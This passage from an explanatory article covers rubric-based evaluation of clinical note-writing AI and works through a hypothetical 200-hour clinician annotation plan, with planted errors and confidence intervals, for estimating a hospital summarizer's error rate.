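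Even these rubrics can go out of date. The clinicians wrote them after comparing three to five of Hyperscribe's notes, so a later version could make errors that no rubric covers. Median scores rose from 84% to 95% over the seven versions, which leaves little room to show further improvement. The researchers also kept a rubric only if the automatic scorer used it to pick the same best and worst notes as the clinician, which may have excluded judgements that are hard to automate.

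Shah and colleagues also had a language model write rubrics for about two cents each. In later experiments, its rubrics agreed with clinicians' rubrics about as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the high scores, which left fewer differences between notes to rank. Model-written rubrics could help cover more cases, but clinicians should still write some to check that the model's criteria for a good note match theirs.

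### A plan for 200 hours

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its summarization tool writes claims that the chart doesn't support. Its charts and summaries resemble VeriFact's, and it has a budget of 200 clinician hours, or $20,000 at $100 an hour. It recruits four clinicians to annotate and a fifth to settle disputes.

| Step | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline and training | Two hours for each of the five clinicians, and two to revise the guideline | 12 |
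| Pilot | All four annotators label the same three patients | 20 |
| Key facts | For each of 40 new patients, one annotator lists three facts before seeing any claims | 3 |
| Planted errors | The fifth clinician writes two false claims for each patient | 7 |
| Labelling | Two annotators label 28 real and two planted claims for each patient | 137 |
| Disputes | The fifth clinician settles about 130 disagreements, at five minutes each | 11 |
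| Reserve | Charts that take longer than expected | 10 |

The hospital draws the 40 patients at random from everyone discharged in the past three months, and leaves the pilot patients out of the results. Annotators don't know which claims are planted. When a verdict relies on a note in the chart, they record which note. Using three annotators per patient would have reduced the sample to about 27. The plan doesn't use a model to choose the claims, because the annotators would still have to read all 40 charts.

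Suppose the panel confirms 11 errors among the 1,120 real claims, or 1.0%, and 52 of the 80 planted errors, or 65%, are marked by at least one annotator. If the annotators notice real errors equally often, there were about 17 real errors (11 / 0.65), and the corrected rate is 1.5%. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so the hospital should report both the 1.0% and the 1.5%.

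With a ρ of 0.05, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from roughly 0.6% to 3.8%. That is enough to rule out a rate of 10%, but not to tell 1% from 2%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.5 percentage points would take about 640 hours of labelling with two annotators per patient, even if the annotators missed nothing.

When the supplier updates the model, the hospital can generate new summaries for the same 40 patients and have an automatic judge check them for the 120 key facts. A sharp drop in the number of facts found would be a reason to delay the update. If the facts are still there, the hospital can use its next clinician hours to label the new model's claims about a fresh random sample of patients.
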